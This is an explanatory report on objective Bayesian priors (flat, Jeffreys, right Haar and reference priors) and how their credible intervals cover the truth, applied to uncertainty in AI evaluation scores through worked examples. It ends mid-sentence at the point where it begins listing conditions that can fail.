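# Objective priors, frequentist coverage and uncertainty estimates in AI systems

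## What is an objective prior, and what would a unique one have to achieve?

An objective prior is a starting probability distribution derived from a statistical model by a formal rule rather than from anyone's opinion. Bayesian statistics describes uncertainty about unknown quantities with probabilities and revises them as data arrive, so it needs a starting distribution. Critics have long found the choice of that distribution arbitrary. Objective priors are one reply to this criticism, because if the model alone determines the prior, two people who share a model and a dataset will reach the same conclusions.

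An AI system may attach a probability to a diagnosis, or its developer may attach a margin of error to its test score. If either number is calculated with Bayesian methods, it depends partly on the prior, so a single prior that every developer had good reason to accept would help.

### Nine passes in ten tests

Suppose an engineer gives an AI system ten tasks and it completes nine. What is its success rate on tasks of that kind? Small test sets are common. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a machine-learning benchmark with 75 tasks among the tests relevant to frontier models. Few people who publish such scores report the uncertainty in them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

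A statistical model gives the probability of every possible dataset, given the values of some unknown parameters. The engineer's model has one parameter, the success rate p, and treats the tests as independent. The probability of x passes and n − x failures in a particular order is then pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ. This expression is called the likelihood when we treat it as a function of p with the data fixed. For nine passes in ten tests, it peaks at p = 0.9, where it is about forty times as high as at p = 0.5.

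The prior is a probability distribution over p before the engineer uses the data. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood and rescales the product to a total probability of 1, which gives the posterior. If the prior is flat, with equal density at every p between 0 and 1, the posterior is Beta(10, 2), where Beta(a, b) is the distribution with density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves a 95% credible interval for the success rate, from 0.587 to 0.977.

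### Flat in what?

Even the flat prior, which looks like the natural way to assume nothing, depends on how we write the unknown. Instead of p, a gambler would use the odds, p/(1 − p), and a statistician fitting a regression would probably use the logarithm of the odds. All three carry the same information, but a prior that is flat in one is not flat in the others.

The change-of-variables formula shows why. If π(p) is the prior density on p, and φ is another way of writing p, then the density on φ is π(p) × |dp/dφ|, where the last factor accounts for the stretching of the scale. A flat prior on p therefore has density 1/(1 + o)² on the odds o, which falls quickly as o increases, and density p(1 − p) on the log-odds, which peaks at even odds.

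A flat prior on the success rate p gives the range from 0.9 to 0.99 a probability of 0.09, less than a quarter of the 0.40 it gives the range from 0.5 to 0.9. In odds, the upper range runs from 9 to 99 and the lower from 1 to 9, so a flat prior on the odds makes the upper range about eleven times as probable as the lower. A flat prior on the log-odds makes them nearly equally probable, because their lengths on that scale are 2.40 and 2.20. An engineer using any of these three priors could claim to have assumed nothing.

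The disagreement carries over to the posterior. The table shows the results for nine passes in ten under four priors, each flat on a different scale. It includes the arcsine scale because a flat prior on that scale is the Jeffreys prior for this model, which a later section derives. The limits for that prior come from *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001).

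| Scale on which the prior is flat | Prior density on p, up to a constant | Posterior | 95% credible interval for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| rate, p | 1 | Beta(10, 2) | 0.587 to 0.977 |
| arcsine of √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | Beta(9.5, 1.5) | 0.619 to 0.989 |
| log-odds | 1/(p(1 − p)) | Beta(9, 1) | 0.664 to 0.997 |
| odds | 1/(1 − p)² | infinite mass | none |

How much this matters depends on the data. Berger, Bernardo and Sun, in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, give an example with 5 successes in 30 trials. The posterior mean is 0.188 under the prior flat in p and 0.177 under the prior flat in the arcsine scale. They call the difference negligible in practice because the posterior standard error is around 0.07, but they still find it unappealing that the answer depends on a rather arbitrary choice of scale.

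That dependence helped to discredit flat priors. Thomas Bayes had used one for this problem in a paper of 1763, and Pierre-Simon Laplace made the practice a general method, giving every unknown parameter a constant prior density. According to Berger and colleagues, Laplace held that one should first find a scale on which different values of the unknown are equally likely, but this only moves the difficulty to the choice of scale. The method was arguably the dominant form of statistical inference until the 1920s, and its dependence on that choice was the chief legitimate complaint against it.

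The problem also arises without a continuous parameter. Kass and Wasserman's 1996 review, *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, repeats an example about whether there is life around the star Sirius. If we assign equal probabilities to "life" and "no life", life gets 1/2. If we split "no life" into "planets but no life" and "no planets", life gets 1/3. The review adds that in practice scientific judgement usually picks a sensible level of detail. That is fair, but it brings back the judgement that a formal rule was supposed to replace.

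The priors in the last two rows of the table are improper, which means that their total mass is infinite. This is because each has a constant density over an infinite range: log-odds run over the whole number line, and odds run from zero to infinity. An improper prior is not a probability distribution, but Bayes' rule may still turn it into one. Berger and colleagues require at minimum that the posterior have finite mass, and they prove that when it does, it is a limit of posteriors from ordinary priors. The prior flat in log-odds meets this condition once the engineer has seen at least one pass and one failure. The prior flat in odds meets it only after two failures, and here there was only one.

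Capping the odds at some large number makes the prior in the last row proper, but the posterior median for p then depends mostly on the cap. With the same nine passes in ten, the median is 0.992 if the engineer caps the odds at a thousand and 0.9998 if the cap is a million.

### Coverage, and two things that resemble it

If several priors can all plausibly represent ignorance, we need another way to choose among them. One candidate is coverage, which comes from frequentist statistics, the school that judges a procedure by its results over repeated datasets. Suppose many engineers each run ten new tests on a system with a fixed success rate and compute a 95% interval for that rate. The procedure's coverage is the share of their intervals that contain the true rate. Brown and colleagues write it as C(p, n) because it depends on the true rate p and the number of tests n.

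For the flat prior on p and ten tests, a binomial calculation gives a coverage of 97.9% when the true rate is 0.5 and 91.4% when it is 0.95. When the true rate is 0.999, the coverage is zero, because even ten passes in ten produce an interval that stops at 0.9977. This happens largely because the interval's upper end is trimmed even when no test has failed. Brown and colleagues avoid the same problem in the Jeffreys interval by extending it to 1 in that case. Doing the same here would not fix the shortfall at 0.95. Some unevenness is also unavoidable, because ten tests can produce only eleven counts and the coverage jumps whenever p crosses the end of one of the eleven intervals.

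Suppose instead that we average the coverage over many systems, with true rates drawn from the flat prior itself. The answer is exactly 95%, and nobody needs an experiment to find it. Draw a rate from the prior, simulate ten tests at that rate, and repeat many times. Among the runs that happen to show nine passes, the rates follow the posterior for nine passes, since that is what Bayes' rule computes. So 95% of them lie in the nine-pass interval. The same goes for every other count, and therefore for all the runs together:

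∫ C(p, n) π(p) dp = Σₓ m(x) × 0.95 = 0.95,

where m(x) is the overall probability of x passes. Programmers use this fact to catch errors. In simulation-based calibration, which *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) describes, they draw parameters from the prior, simulate data, fit the model and check that each true parameter looks like a random draw from its own posterior. A failure points to faulty computation.

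Passing this check, however, is not evidence for the prior, because every proper prior passes when the true values are drawn from it. *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (2023) points out that a method can pass even if it ignores the data and returns the prior. In the running example, an engineer could skip the tests and always report the interval from 0.025 to 0.975. This interval's coverage averages 95% under the flat prior, but at any fixed rate it is either 100% or zero.

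This affects how to read published comparisons. In their main experiment on independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates from a flat distribution and simulated 200 datasets for each rate at each of several test-set sizes. Credible intervals from a flat prior had close to their stated coverage, which was guaranteed because the true rates were drawn from that same prior. The experiment is informative about the competing methods (the usual 95% interval based on a normal approximation covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions), but it could not have counted against the flat prior. The appendix tests the flat prior better, with true rates drawn from other distributions or fixed at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. When the prior did not match the distribution of the true rates, its intervals tended to be too wide, though this problem shrank fairly quickly with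 more data.

The mistake is easy to make because "coverage" has more than one definition. *Coverage is not enough* (2026), on statistical inference in cosmology, defines it with both the parameter and the data drawn from the prior model, and treats it as a matter of self-consistency. In this report, coverage always refers to a fixed true value of the parameter, because an engineer has one system with one success rate and no reason to think that rate was drawn at random from all possible rates.

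Predictive coverage is the share of new outcomes, rather than parameter values, that fall inside a method's forecasts. If the engineer knew that p was exactly 0.9, the interval for p would shrink to a point, but the result of the next 20 tests would still be uncertain. A forecast of 16 to 20 passes would be right about 96% of the time. A method can achieve good predictive coverage without estimating any parameter well.

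Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, averaged over many predictions. If an AI system answers a thousand questions with a stated confidence of 90% and gets 900 right, it is calibrated on them. It would still be calibrated if it got every question right in one half of the set and only 80% right in the other. A well-calibrated system can therefore be seriously wrong about a particular group of questions, and its calibration doesn't determine its coverage at a fixed true value.

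### Three demands

A prior would have to meet three requirements to be the only defensible one for AI systems. The rule that produces it must give the same prior to everyone who starts from the same model, whatever scale they use. Its credible intervals must have their stated coverage for each fixed true parameter value, or come as close as the data permit. And the rule must apply to models with very many learned parameters, such as neural networks.

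Kass and Wasserman say a default prior can be read as a formal representation of ignorance or as a public convention, like a unit of length. Harold Jeffreys, whose rule most later work builds on, moved towards the second reading and wrote that international agreement could settle the choice among equally good methods. Berger and colleagues likewise hold that "there is no unambiguous objectivity" and look for priors with desirable properties that the profession can agree to use. Agreement could make any prior the unique default, such as the flat prior for p, but we would still want a reason to follow it. Coverage is a reason that people who reject the whole Bayesian approach can accept, and theorems discussed later show when objective priors have it.

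The demand about size is the hardest to meet, because a prior matters most when there are few data relative to the number of parameters. With one parameter and plenty of data, the choice of prior barely changes the result. If the AI system had passed 900 of 1,000 tests, a prior flat in p and one flat in log-odds would give intervals whose endpoints differ by less than 0.001.

Adding parameters can undo this. Kass and Wasserman describe a standard example with many unknown quantities, each measured once with a normal error of standard deviation 1. With a flat prior on every quantity, the 95% interval for any single one has exactly 95% coverage. But if there are 100 quantities that all equal 1, the sum of their squares is 100, while its posterior mean is about 300 on average. Measurement noise adds 100 to the sum of the squared measurements, and the posterior's spread adds another 100. The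 posterior standard deviation is only about 32, so the true sum lies about six standard deviations below the posterior mean. Charles Stein proved in 1959 that the coverage of one-sided credible intervals for this sum falls to zero as the number of quantities grows, provided that the sum does not grow too fast.

Each measurement and each flat prior is reasonable on its own, but a hundred flat priors together strongly favor a large sum, and one measurement per quantity is too little data to correct this. Very wide proper priors have much the same effect. Kass and Wasserman conclude that default priors are reasonable where the data dominate, but that when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters, "it is dangerous to put faith in any 'default' solution".

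## How does a symmetry of the problem determine a prior?

The laws of probability don't determine the scale on which a prior should be flat. In some models, however, we can transform the data and the unknowns together and get a problem of the same form. Such a symmetry restricts the choice of prior, sometimes to a single one.

Suppose a sensor takes five readings of a processor's temperature: 71, 73, 74, 75 and 77 degrees Celsius. An engineer treats them as independent draws from a normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation σ are unknown. In Fahrenheit, each reading x becomes 32 + 1.8x. The converted readings also follow a normal distribution, with mean 32 + 1.8μ and standard deviation 1.8σ, so estimating these two numbers is the same kind of problem as estimating μ and σ.

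The conversions that turn x into a + bx, with b positive, form a group. Doing two in a row gives another conversion of the same type, and every conversion has another that undoes it. Converting the readings also changes the parameters from (μ, σ) to (a + bμ, bσ). The normal model is invariant under this group because the converted readings are still normally distributed, with the converted parameters.

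### Equivalent problems and equal priors

*Prior Probabilities* (1968), by the physicist Jaynes, bases a rule for priors on such symmetries. He argued that if two problems have the same form and we have the same information about both, we should give them the same prior.

In a location model, the only unknown is a location μ, and each reading is μ plus noise from a known distribution. If we add b to every reading, the new readings have location μ′ = μ + b and the same noise. If μ has prior density f, the change-of-variables formula gives μ′ the density f(μ′ − b). But someone who starts from the shifted readings faces an identical problem, so they should use f as the prior density for μ′. Therefore f(μ′) = f(μ′ − b) for every b, which is true only if f is constant, so the prior for a location is flat.

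Now let the unknown be a scale σ, with each reading equal to σ times known noise. Multiplying the readings by a gives them scale σ′ = aσ, whose density is f(σ′/a)/a. Equating this with f(σ′) and setting σ′ = a gives f(a) = f(1)/a, so the prior for a scale is proportional to 1/σ. This prior is flat in log σ, so it gives the range from 1 to 10 the same weight as the range from 10 to 100.

Jaynes also applied the argument to the rate of a random process. Two observers count the same events with watches that run at different speeds, so one observer's rate is a fixed multiple of the other's. If both are completely ignorant of the time scale, their priors should have the same form, and only a prior proportional to 1/rate has the same form for both observers.

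Norton disputes this step in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008). If one observer measures a time in minutes and the other in seconds, both can know that the second number is 60 times the first, so their states of knowledge differ. Norton treats a symmetry as binding only if swapping the two descriptions leaves everything as it was, like swapping the labels on two outcomes. He grants that Jaynes's step is plausible, but plausibility is weaker than the consistency Jaynes appealed to. We would therefore like another reason to use these priors, and coverage provides one.

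### Two unknowns, two invariant priors

When both μ and σ are unknown, as for the processor, symmetry leads to two different priors. The pair (μ, σ) can itself be treated as a conversion that turns standard noise z, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, into a reading μ + σz. There are two priors because we can combine this conversion with another conversion (a, b) in either order.

- If (a, b) comes after (μ, σ), the reading becomes a + b(μ + σz), and the pair becomes (a + bμ, bσ). This is what a change of units does.
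- If (a, b) comes before (μ, σ), the reading is μ + σ(a + bz), and the pair becomes (μ + aσ, bσ). With b = 1 and a = 1.645, for example, the mean gives way to the 95th percentile as the measure of location.

A Haar measure assigns a weight to every region of the group so that one of these operations leaves all the weights unchanged. For the left Haar measure, that operation is the change of units, and for the right Haar measure, it is the change to the noise. Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, cites the general result that both measures exist and are unique up to a constant factor, for a broad class of groups that includes this one.

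We can find both densities by following a small rectangle with sides dμ and dσ. A change of units multiplies both sides by b, so the area grows by a factor of b². To keep the rectangle's prior weight the same, the density must fall by a factor of b² when σ grows by a factor of b, so it is proportional to 1/σ². A change to the noise multiplies only the σ side by b. It also moves μ by a multiple of σ, which slants the rectangle but doesn't change its area. The area therefore grows only by a factor of b, and the density is proportional to 1/σ.

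For this model, the right Haar prior is therefore 1/σ and the left Haar prior is 1/σ². The latter is also the Jeffreys prior, though Ghosh notes that Jeffreys himself recommended a different prior for models of this type.

If a change of units, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, must leave the prior exactly the same, the prior is 1/σ². Jaynes obtained 1/σ because he used a different transformation, which adds b to μ and multiplies σ by a, but does not multiply μ. No change of units does this. To apply it to the readings, the engineer would have to stretch them around their true mean, which she doesn't know.

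Multiplying an improper prior by a constant does not change the posterior, so we might loosen the requirement and ask only that the converted prior be proportional to the original. Every prior of the form 1/σᵏ meets this looser requirement. All of them give Fahrenheit answers that are exact conversions of the Celsius answers, so we cannot choose k by requiring consistency between units.

### Why right Haar intervals have exact coverage

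Coverage does settle it. The proof compares two views of the noise, one with the parameters fixed and one with the data fixed.

We can write each reading as μ + σz, where z is standard normal noise. If the noise values in the sample have mean z̄ and standard deviation w, the readings have mean x̄ = μ + σz̄ and standard deviation s = σw. Over repeated datasets with μ and σ fixed, the pair (z̄, w) has a density q that does not depend on μ or σ.

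Now take the Bayesian view, in which x̄ and s are fixed numbers and μ and σ are uncertain. Each possible (μ, σ) corresponds to exactly one noise pair, with z̄ = (x̄ − μ)/σ and w = s/σ. The posterior for the noise follows in three steps:

1. The likelihood of the observed x̄ and s is q(z̄, w)/σ², because σ stretches both quantities.
2. Multiplying by the prior π(μ, σ) gives the posterior density of (μ, σ), up to a constant.
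3. Rewriting this as a density over (z̄, w) multiplies it by σ³/s.

The result is q(z̄, w) × σπ(μ, σ)/s. If π is 1/σ, the factors of σ cancel. Since s is fixed, the result is then proportional to q, the distribution the noise had before anyone saw the data.

Any quantity that depends only on the noise therefore has the same distribution from both points of view. Statisticians call such a quantity a pivot. The one we need is

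T = √n (x̄ − μ)/s = √n z̄/w,

which follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal. For five readings, T lies between −2.776 and 2.776 with probability 95%. With μ fixed, this means that the interval x̄ ± 2.776 s/√5 contains μ in 95% of datasets. With the data fixed and the right Haar prior, it means that the same interval holds 95% of the posterior probability. The two percentages agree at every value of μ and σ, whereas the identity in the previous section held only on average over the prior.

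Marchand and Strawderman (2012) state the general lemma in *On Bayesian credible sets in restricted parameter space problems*. It requires that the possible data, the parameter values and the transformations in the group all correspond one to one, and that the pivot stay the same when we transform the data and the parameters together. In the normal model, the data meet the first condition once we summarize them by x̄ and s. Ghosh reports that intervals for either μ or σ have exact coverage in every location–scale model, where each reading is μ plus σ times noise of a known shape, normal or not.

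With the prior 1/σ², the same calculation leaves an extra factor of 1/σ, which is proportional to w. The posterior therefore gives too much weight to large values of the noise, and hence to small values of σ, which makes the intervals too narrow. Integrating over σ gives μ a t distribution with n degrees of freedom instead of n − 1, and multiplies its scale by √((n − 1)/n).

The five processor readings have a mean of 74 degrees, and s/√5 is exactly 1 degree. The right Haar prior gives an interval for the mean of 71.2 to 76.8 degrees, and the 1/σ² prior gives a narrower one of 71.7 to 76.3. The coverage of the narrower interval is the probability that a t variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom lies within h of zero, where h is the interval's half-width divided by s/√n.

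| Readings, n | Half-width with 1/σ (units of s/√n) | Coverage with 1/σ | Half-width with 1/σ² (units of s/√n) | Coverage with 1/σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 95% | 3.04 | 79.8% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 95% | 2.60 | 87.8% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 95% | 2.30 | 91.7% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 95% | 2.11 | 93.6% |

The gap is large with two or three readings and closes as data accumulate. Intervals for σ are also affected. With five readings, the 95% interval from the 1/σ² prior covers the true σ 92.2% of the time. Most of the misses understate σ, which is the dangerous direction. The whole interval lies below the true value in 6.6% of datasets, instead of the intended 2.5%.

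Exact coverage also extends to forecasts. Sweeting (2008), in *On predictive probability matching priors*, reports a 2002 theorem of Severini, Mukerjee and Ghosh. If a model has a suitable group, the right Haar prior gives exact predictive coverage for every prediction region that transforms along with the data. For the sixth temperature reading, the right Haar prior gives a forecast of 74 ± 6.8 degrees, which has 95% predictive coverage. The 1/σ² prior gives 74 ± 5.6 degrees, which has 91.7% predictive coverage, the same as the coverage of its interval for the mean.

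Sweeting shows that only the right Haar prior achieves even approximate agreement in a model with such a group, where approximate means that the error shrinks faster than 1/n for the predictive quantiles at every level. This result is a firmer basis for choosing 1/σ than the argument about ignorance, because it doesn't depend on whether two observers are in the same state of knowledge.

However, this guarantee holds only when the problem has the full symmetry. Suppose the engineer knows that the processor cannot be cooler than the room and cuts the prior off at room temperature. A downward shift can now move a possible mean to an impossible one, so the group no longer fits the problem and the coverage is no longer exact. For a class of intervals in problems with such a lower bound, Marchand and Strawderman prove that the coverage of a 95% credible interval always exceeds 0.95/1.05, or about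 90.5%. They describe exact agreement between credibility and coverage as very much the exception.

### When does symmetry leave only one prior?

Each derivation above fixed the density at one parameter value and used the group to determine the density at every other value. This works only if some transformation in the group maps any given parameter value to any other. Conversions of the form a + bx meet this condition in the normal model, since a and b can be chosen to turn any mean and standard deviation into any others.

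If the group's transformations cannot take every parameter value to every other, the values fall into separate sets called orbits. Transformations move values within an orbit but never from one orbit to another. Invariance then fixes the prior's relative weights within each orbit but leaves the weighting between orbits free.

Suppose the five readings are weights in kilograms. Changing to pounds multiplies every reading by a constant b, but the engineer may not accept that adding a constant leaves the problem unchanged, because zero weight has a physical meaning. The remaining transformations take (μ, σ) to (bμ, bσ) and leave the ratio μ/σ unchanged. A prior of the form g(μ/σ)/σ² is now exactly invariant for any non-negative function g. The symmetry therefore allows one engineer to concentrate the prior on ratios near 1, where the spread of the readings is about as large as their mean, and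 another to concentrate it on ratios near 100.

Symmetry is less help in choosing a prior for an AI system's success rate p, because the only obvious transformation of the data is to swap passes and failures, which turns p into 1 − p. Each orbit contains just two values, such as 0.9 and 0.1. Any prior symmetric around 0.5 is invariant, including three of the four priors from the previous section, namely those flat in p, in the arcsine scale and in the log-odds. Norton describes the same freedom for an unknown ratio of water to wine between 1/2 and 2. Swapping the names of the liquids turns the ratio into its reciprocal, so we can choose almost any density between 1 and 2 and use the symmetry to work out the density between 1/2 and 1.

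Larger groups do not always help, because a model can have two groups that each connect all its parameter values but have different right Haar priors. The symmetries of neural networks leave a great many orbits. The sections on models with several unknowns and on neural network symmetries cover these cases.

### Who decides which symmetries a problem has?

Joseph Bertrand's chord puzzle is the standard test of whether symmetry can come from the statement of a problem alone. In the late 1880s Bertrand, a French mathematician, asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. A chord is longer exactly when its midpoint lies within half a radius of the center. If all distances from the center to the midpoint are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. If the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle's area,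 the answer is 1/4. If the chord's direction from a point on the circumference is uniformly distributed, the answer is 1/3. Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed.

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, disagreed. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size, position or orientation, so if the question has an answer at all, it cannot depend on them. Jaynes took these requirements one at a time and looked for the density of the chord's midpoint:

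- Because the orientation doesn't matter, the density depends only on the distance from the center.
- Because the size doesn't matter, the probability that the midpoint lies within a distance r of the center must be (r/R)^q, where R is the circle's radius and q is some positive constant. The uniform directions behind Bertrand's 1/3 are excluded, because they give the midpoint a density of a different form. The uniform distances behind 1/2 correspond to q = 1, and the uniform area behind 1/4 to q = 2.
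- Because the position doesn't matter, two overlapping circles must give the same probability to the same set of lines crossing both. This holds only if q = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

The constant q is free after the second step for much the same reason that k was free in 1/σᵏ. A change of size fixes the density only up to a constant factor, so another requirement is needed to determine q. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the prediction.

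Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, accepts the result of the experiment but denies that it follows from the three symmetries. Drory thinks Jaynes had straws in mind from the start, and that this shaped the equation for a change of position. Suppose we throw darts instead, and draw the chord whose midpoint is the dart. If we move the circle, the dart stays where it is and the chord changes. Indifference to position now means that the dart is equally likely to land anywhere in the circle, so q = 2 and the answer is 1/4.

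Drory also obtains 1/3. We spin a needle at the circle's center to choose a point on the circumference, then spin it again at that point to choose the chord's direction. The calculation uses only angles, so the circle's size and position impose no condition. Each spin's zero direction is arbitrary, and if neither choice of zero should matter, both angles must be uniformly distributed. All three of Bertrand's answers are therefore compatible with symmetry under rotation and changes of scale and position, and which one we get depends on how we select the chord.

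Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, reaches a similar verdict with a different argument. Jaynes's last step links chords in different circles because the same straw crosses both. But Bertrand asked only about chords of a circle, without requiring that a chord in one circle come with a chord in another. Shackel concludes that Jaynes solved a narrower problem, about lines falling on a plane. According to Shackel, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen seems to accept Jaynes's answer for the chord, but points to a different problem that Jaynes admitted he could not solve.

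That problem is to find the probability that a mixture of water and wine is at least three-quarters wine, given that it is at least half wine. Jaynes suggested that the question leaves so much open that it has too many symmetries for any distribution to satisfy. Norton proves that this can happen. Suppose we know only that x lies between 0 and 1. We can redescribe x as 1 − x or as 1 − √(2x − x²), both of which also lie between 0 and 1 and are their own inverses. If the prior is invariant under the first, the range above 0.5 has the same probability as the range below 0.5. If it is also invariant under the second, the range above 0.134 has that same probability too. The probability between 0.134 and 0.5 must then be zero, and repeating the argument at other points shows that it is zero everywhere.

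Norton concludes that complete ignorance cannot be represented by a probability distribution. For statistics, it is enough to conclude that the symmetries have to come from something more definite than ignorance. A statistical model can supply them, so Drory's objection is less serious for right Haar priors than for Jaynes's treatment of the chord. The engineer's normal model describes how the readings arise, and anyone can check by algebra which transformations preserve it. She still has to choose the model and decide, for instance, whether shifting the zero of the scale really leaves the problem unchanged. But once two people agree on those points, the group of transformations no longer depends on their intuitions about randomness.

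Jaynes's own prior for a success rate lacks this support. He imagined a large population with conflicting beliefs about p, who all receive the same new evidence. By Bayes' rule, the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If the population is so confused that its overall spread of beliefs doesn't change, that spread must be flat in the log-odds. But this transformation acts on beliefs, and no rearrangement of ten test results corresponds to it. The binomial model therefore gives no reason to adopt this symmetry, and the theorem on exact coverage doesn't apply.

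Jaynes defended the log-odds prior with the example of a chemist who sees one sample of an unknown compound dissolve and immediately infers that all samples will. With this prior, a single success puts nearly all the weight next to p = 1. That may suit a pure compound, whose samples are alike, but it would be a poor way to judge an AI system that has passed ten tests out of ten, because the next task may be quite unlike the first ten.

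## How are Jeffreys and reference priors built when no symmetry group is available?

The only obvious symmetry in the ten-test problem is swapping passes and failures. Many priors are unchanged by that swap, so it doesn't determine which one to use. In 1946 Harold Jeffreys published a rule that needs no symmetry. It uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of the data changes with the parameter.

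### Fisher information and the Jeffreys prior

To calculate the Fisher information, we take the logarithm of the likelihood and differentiate it with respect to the parameter. This derivative, the score, is positive when a slightly larger parameter would make the data more probable. The Fisher information is the average squared score over the datasets that the model could produce:

I(θ) = E[(d log p(x | θ)/dθ)²].

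In a single test with success rate p, a pass has probability p and score 1/p, and a failure has probability 1 − p and score −1/(1 − p). Therefore

I(p) = p × 1/p² + (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)).

Ten independent tests carry ten times this information, but a constant factor does not change the prior. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the information, 1/√(p(1 − p)), so it is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. After x passes in n tests, the posterior is Beta(x + 1/2, n − x + 1/2), so nine passes in ten give Beta(9.5, 1.5), as in the table of four priors.

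The square root makes the Jeffreys density inversely proportional to the standard error of the observed pass rate. After 100 tests, that standard error is 0.05 if the true rate p is 0.5, but only 0.01 if p is 0.99, so the density is about five times as high at 0.99 as at 0.5. Small ranges of p get equal weight when they span the same number of standard errors, which means the data can separate their endpoints equally well. On the arcsine scale the standard error is nearly the same everywhere, so the Jeffreys prior is flat there. According to Kass and Wasserman, Jeffreys reached the rule geometrically, by treating the divergence between two neighboring distributions as a squared distance and giving equal weight to equal volumes.

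### Agreement between scales

The rule gives the same prior on every scale, and the proof takes three lines. Let φ be another way of writing θ. By the chain rule, the score for φ is the score for θ times dθ/dφ. That factor does not depend on the data, so squaring and averaging gives

I(φ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)², and hence √I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|.

This is the change-of-variables formula for a density, so an engineer who applies the rule to the odds o gets the same prior as one who applies it to p and then converts. The first engineer's prior has a density proportional to 1/((1 + o)√o) and gives odds from 9 to 99 a probability of 0.141. Those odds correspond to success rates from 0.9 to 0.99, and the second engineer's prior gives that range the same probability.

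With several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix of expected products of scores, and the Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of its determinant. Changing coordinates multiplies the determinant by the square of the Jacobian determinant of the old parameters with respect to the new ones. The square root therefore transforms as a density does, so the prior is still invariant under reparameterization.

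Statisticians call this property invariance, but it differs from the invariance of the normal model under a change of units. A change of units alters the data as well as the parameters, and few models keep their form when both change. Writing a success rate as odds leaves the ten test results as they were. We can relabel the parameter of any model in this way, so we learn nothing about a model from being able to do it.

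For the same reason, agreement between scales cannot single out one prior. We could instead average the cube of the score's absolute value and take the cube root. The chain rule again supplies a factor of |dθ/dφ|, so this rule also agrees between scales, but for one test it gives a density proportional to (1/p² + 1/(1 − p)²)^(1/3), which is not the Jeffreys prior. Ghosh derives another scale-independent prior by measuring the distance between prior and posterior with a chi-square formula. The square has the advantage that its average adds up over independent observations, so one test and ten tests lead to the same prior, which is not true of the cube. Information theory provides a stronger case for the Jeffreys prior.

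### Maximizing what the data could teach

In 1979 the Spanish statistician José Bernardo proposed choosing the prior that leaves the most to learn from the data. Bernardo (2005), in *Reference Analysis*, sets out the method. It starts from the mutual information between the parameter and the data, which is the average, over parameters and datasets, of

log [π(θ | x)/π(θ)],

where π(θ) is the prior density and π(θ | x) the posterior density. If the prior is already concentrated near one value, the data can add little and the mutual information is small.

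We might maximize this quantity for the experiment at hand. For one test of an AI system, however, the maximizing prior puts half its probability on p = 0 and half on p = 1, because a single result would then reveal p exactly. Priors of this type usually put all their probability on a few separate points and change with the sample size. A later section discusses whether they are useful.

Bernardo avoids them by imagining k independent repetitions of the whole experiment and letting k grow without limit. The total information then becomes infinite, since it takes infinitely many digits to specify a real number. But it grows at the same rate for every reasonable prior. In a smooth model with one parameter, it is approximately

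½ log k + c + ∫ π(θ) log [√I(θ)/π(θ)] dθ,

where c is a constant. Only the integral depends on the prior. Among proper priors it is largest when π is proportional to √I, because any other choice subtracts a positive divergence between the two densities. The maximizing prior, called the reference prior, is therefore the Jeffreys prior in this case. The margin can be small. For a success rate, a flat prior falls short of the maximum by only 0.21 bits, however many repetitions we imagine.

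This argument has a gap when the prior is improper, because the information from an infinite prior is not defined. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009) close the gap in *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors* with a two-condition definition.

- **Missing information.** Take any bounded range of the parameter, cut the reference prior and a rival prior off outside it, and rescale both to a total of 1. As k grows, the reference prior must yield at least as much expected information as the rival, and this must hold for every such range and every rival.
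- **Permissibility.** Every possible dataset must give a posterior of finite mass. That posterior must also be close to the one we would get by cutting the prior off at very wide limits, on average over the datasets that the cut-off prior predicts.

The averaging matters because requiring closeness only for each single dataset is too weak a condition. Berger and colleagues take an example from Fraser, Monette and Ng, in which θ is a positive whole number and x is equally likely to be 2θ, 2θ + 1 or half of θ rounded down. If every θ has equal prior weight, the posterior gives probability 2/3 to the pair 2x and 2x + 1, but that pair contains the true θ in only a third of datasets. For any fixed x, the posteriors from priors cut off at wider and wider limits converge to this one, but the discrepancy averaged over datasets does not shrink to zero. A prior proportional to 1/θ meets the averaging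 condition, and its intervals have the correct coverage.

The 2009 paper also gives a procedure for finding the prior. At a chosen value of θ, we simulate k repetitions of the experiment, compute the posterior from any convenient starting prior, and record the logarithm of the posterior density at the chosen θ. We then average this logarithm over many simulations and exponentiate the average. As k grows, the results at different values of θ become proportional to the reference prior. For a success rate p, the posterior after k tests is nearly normal with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/k), so its height near the true value is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), and we recover Beta(1/2, 1/2). Bernardo applies the procedure numerically to exponential waiting times, using 500 simulated samples of 25 observations at each of nine rates.

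The reference prior equals the Jeffreys prior when the model has one continuous parameter, the posterior becomes normal in large samples with a spread set by the Fisher information, and the Jeffreys prior is permissible. Each of these conditions can fail:

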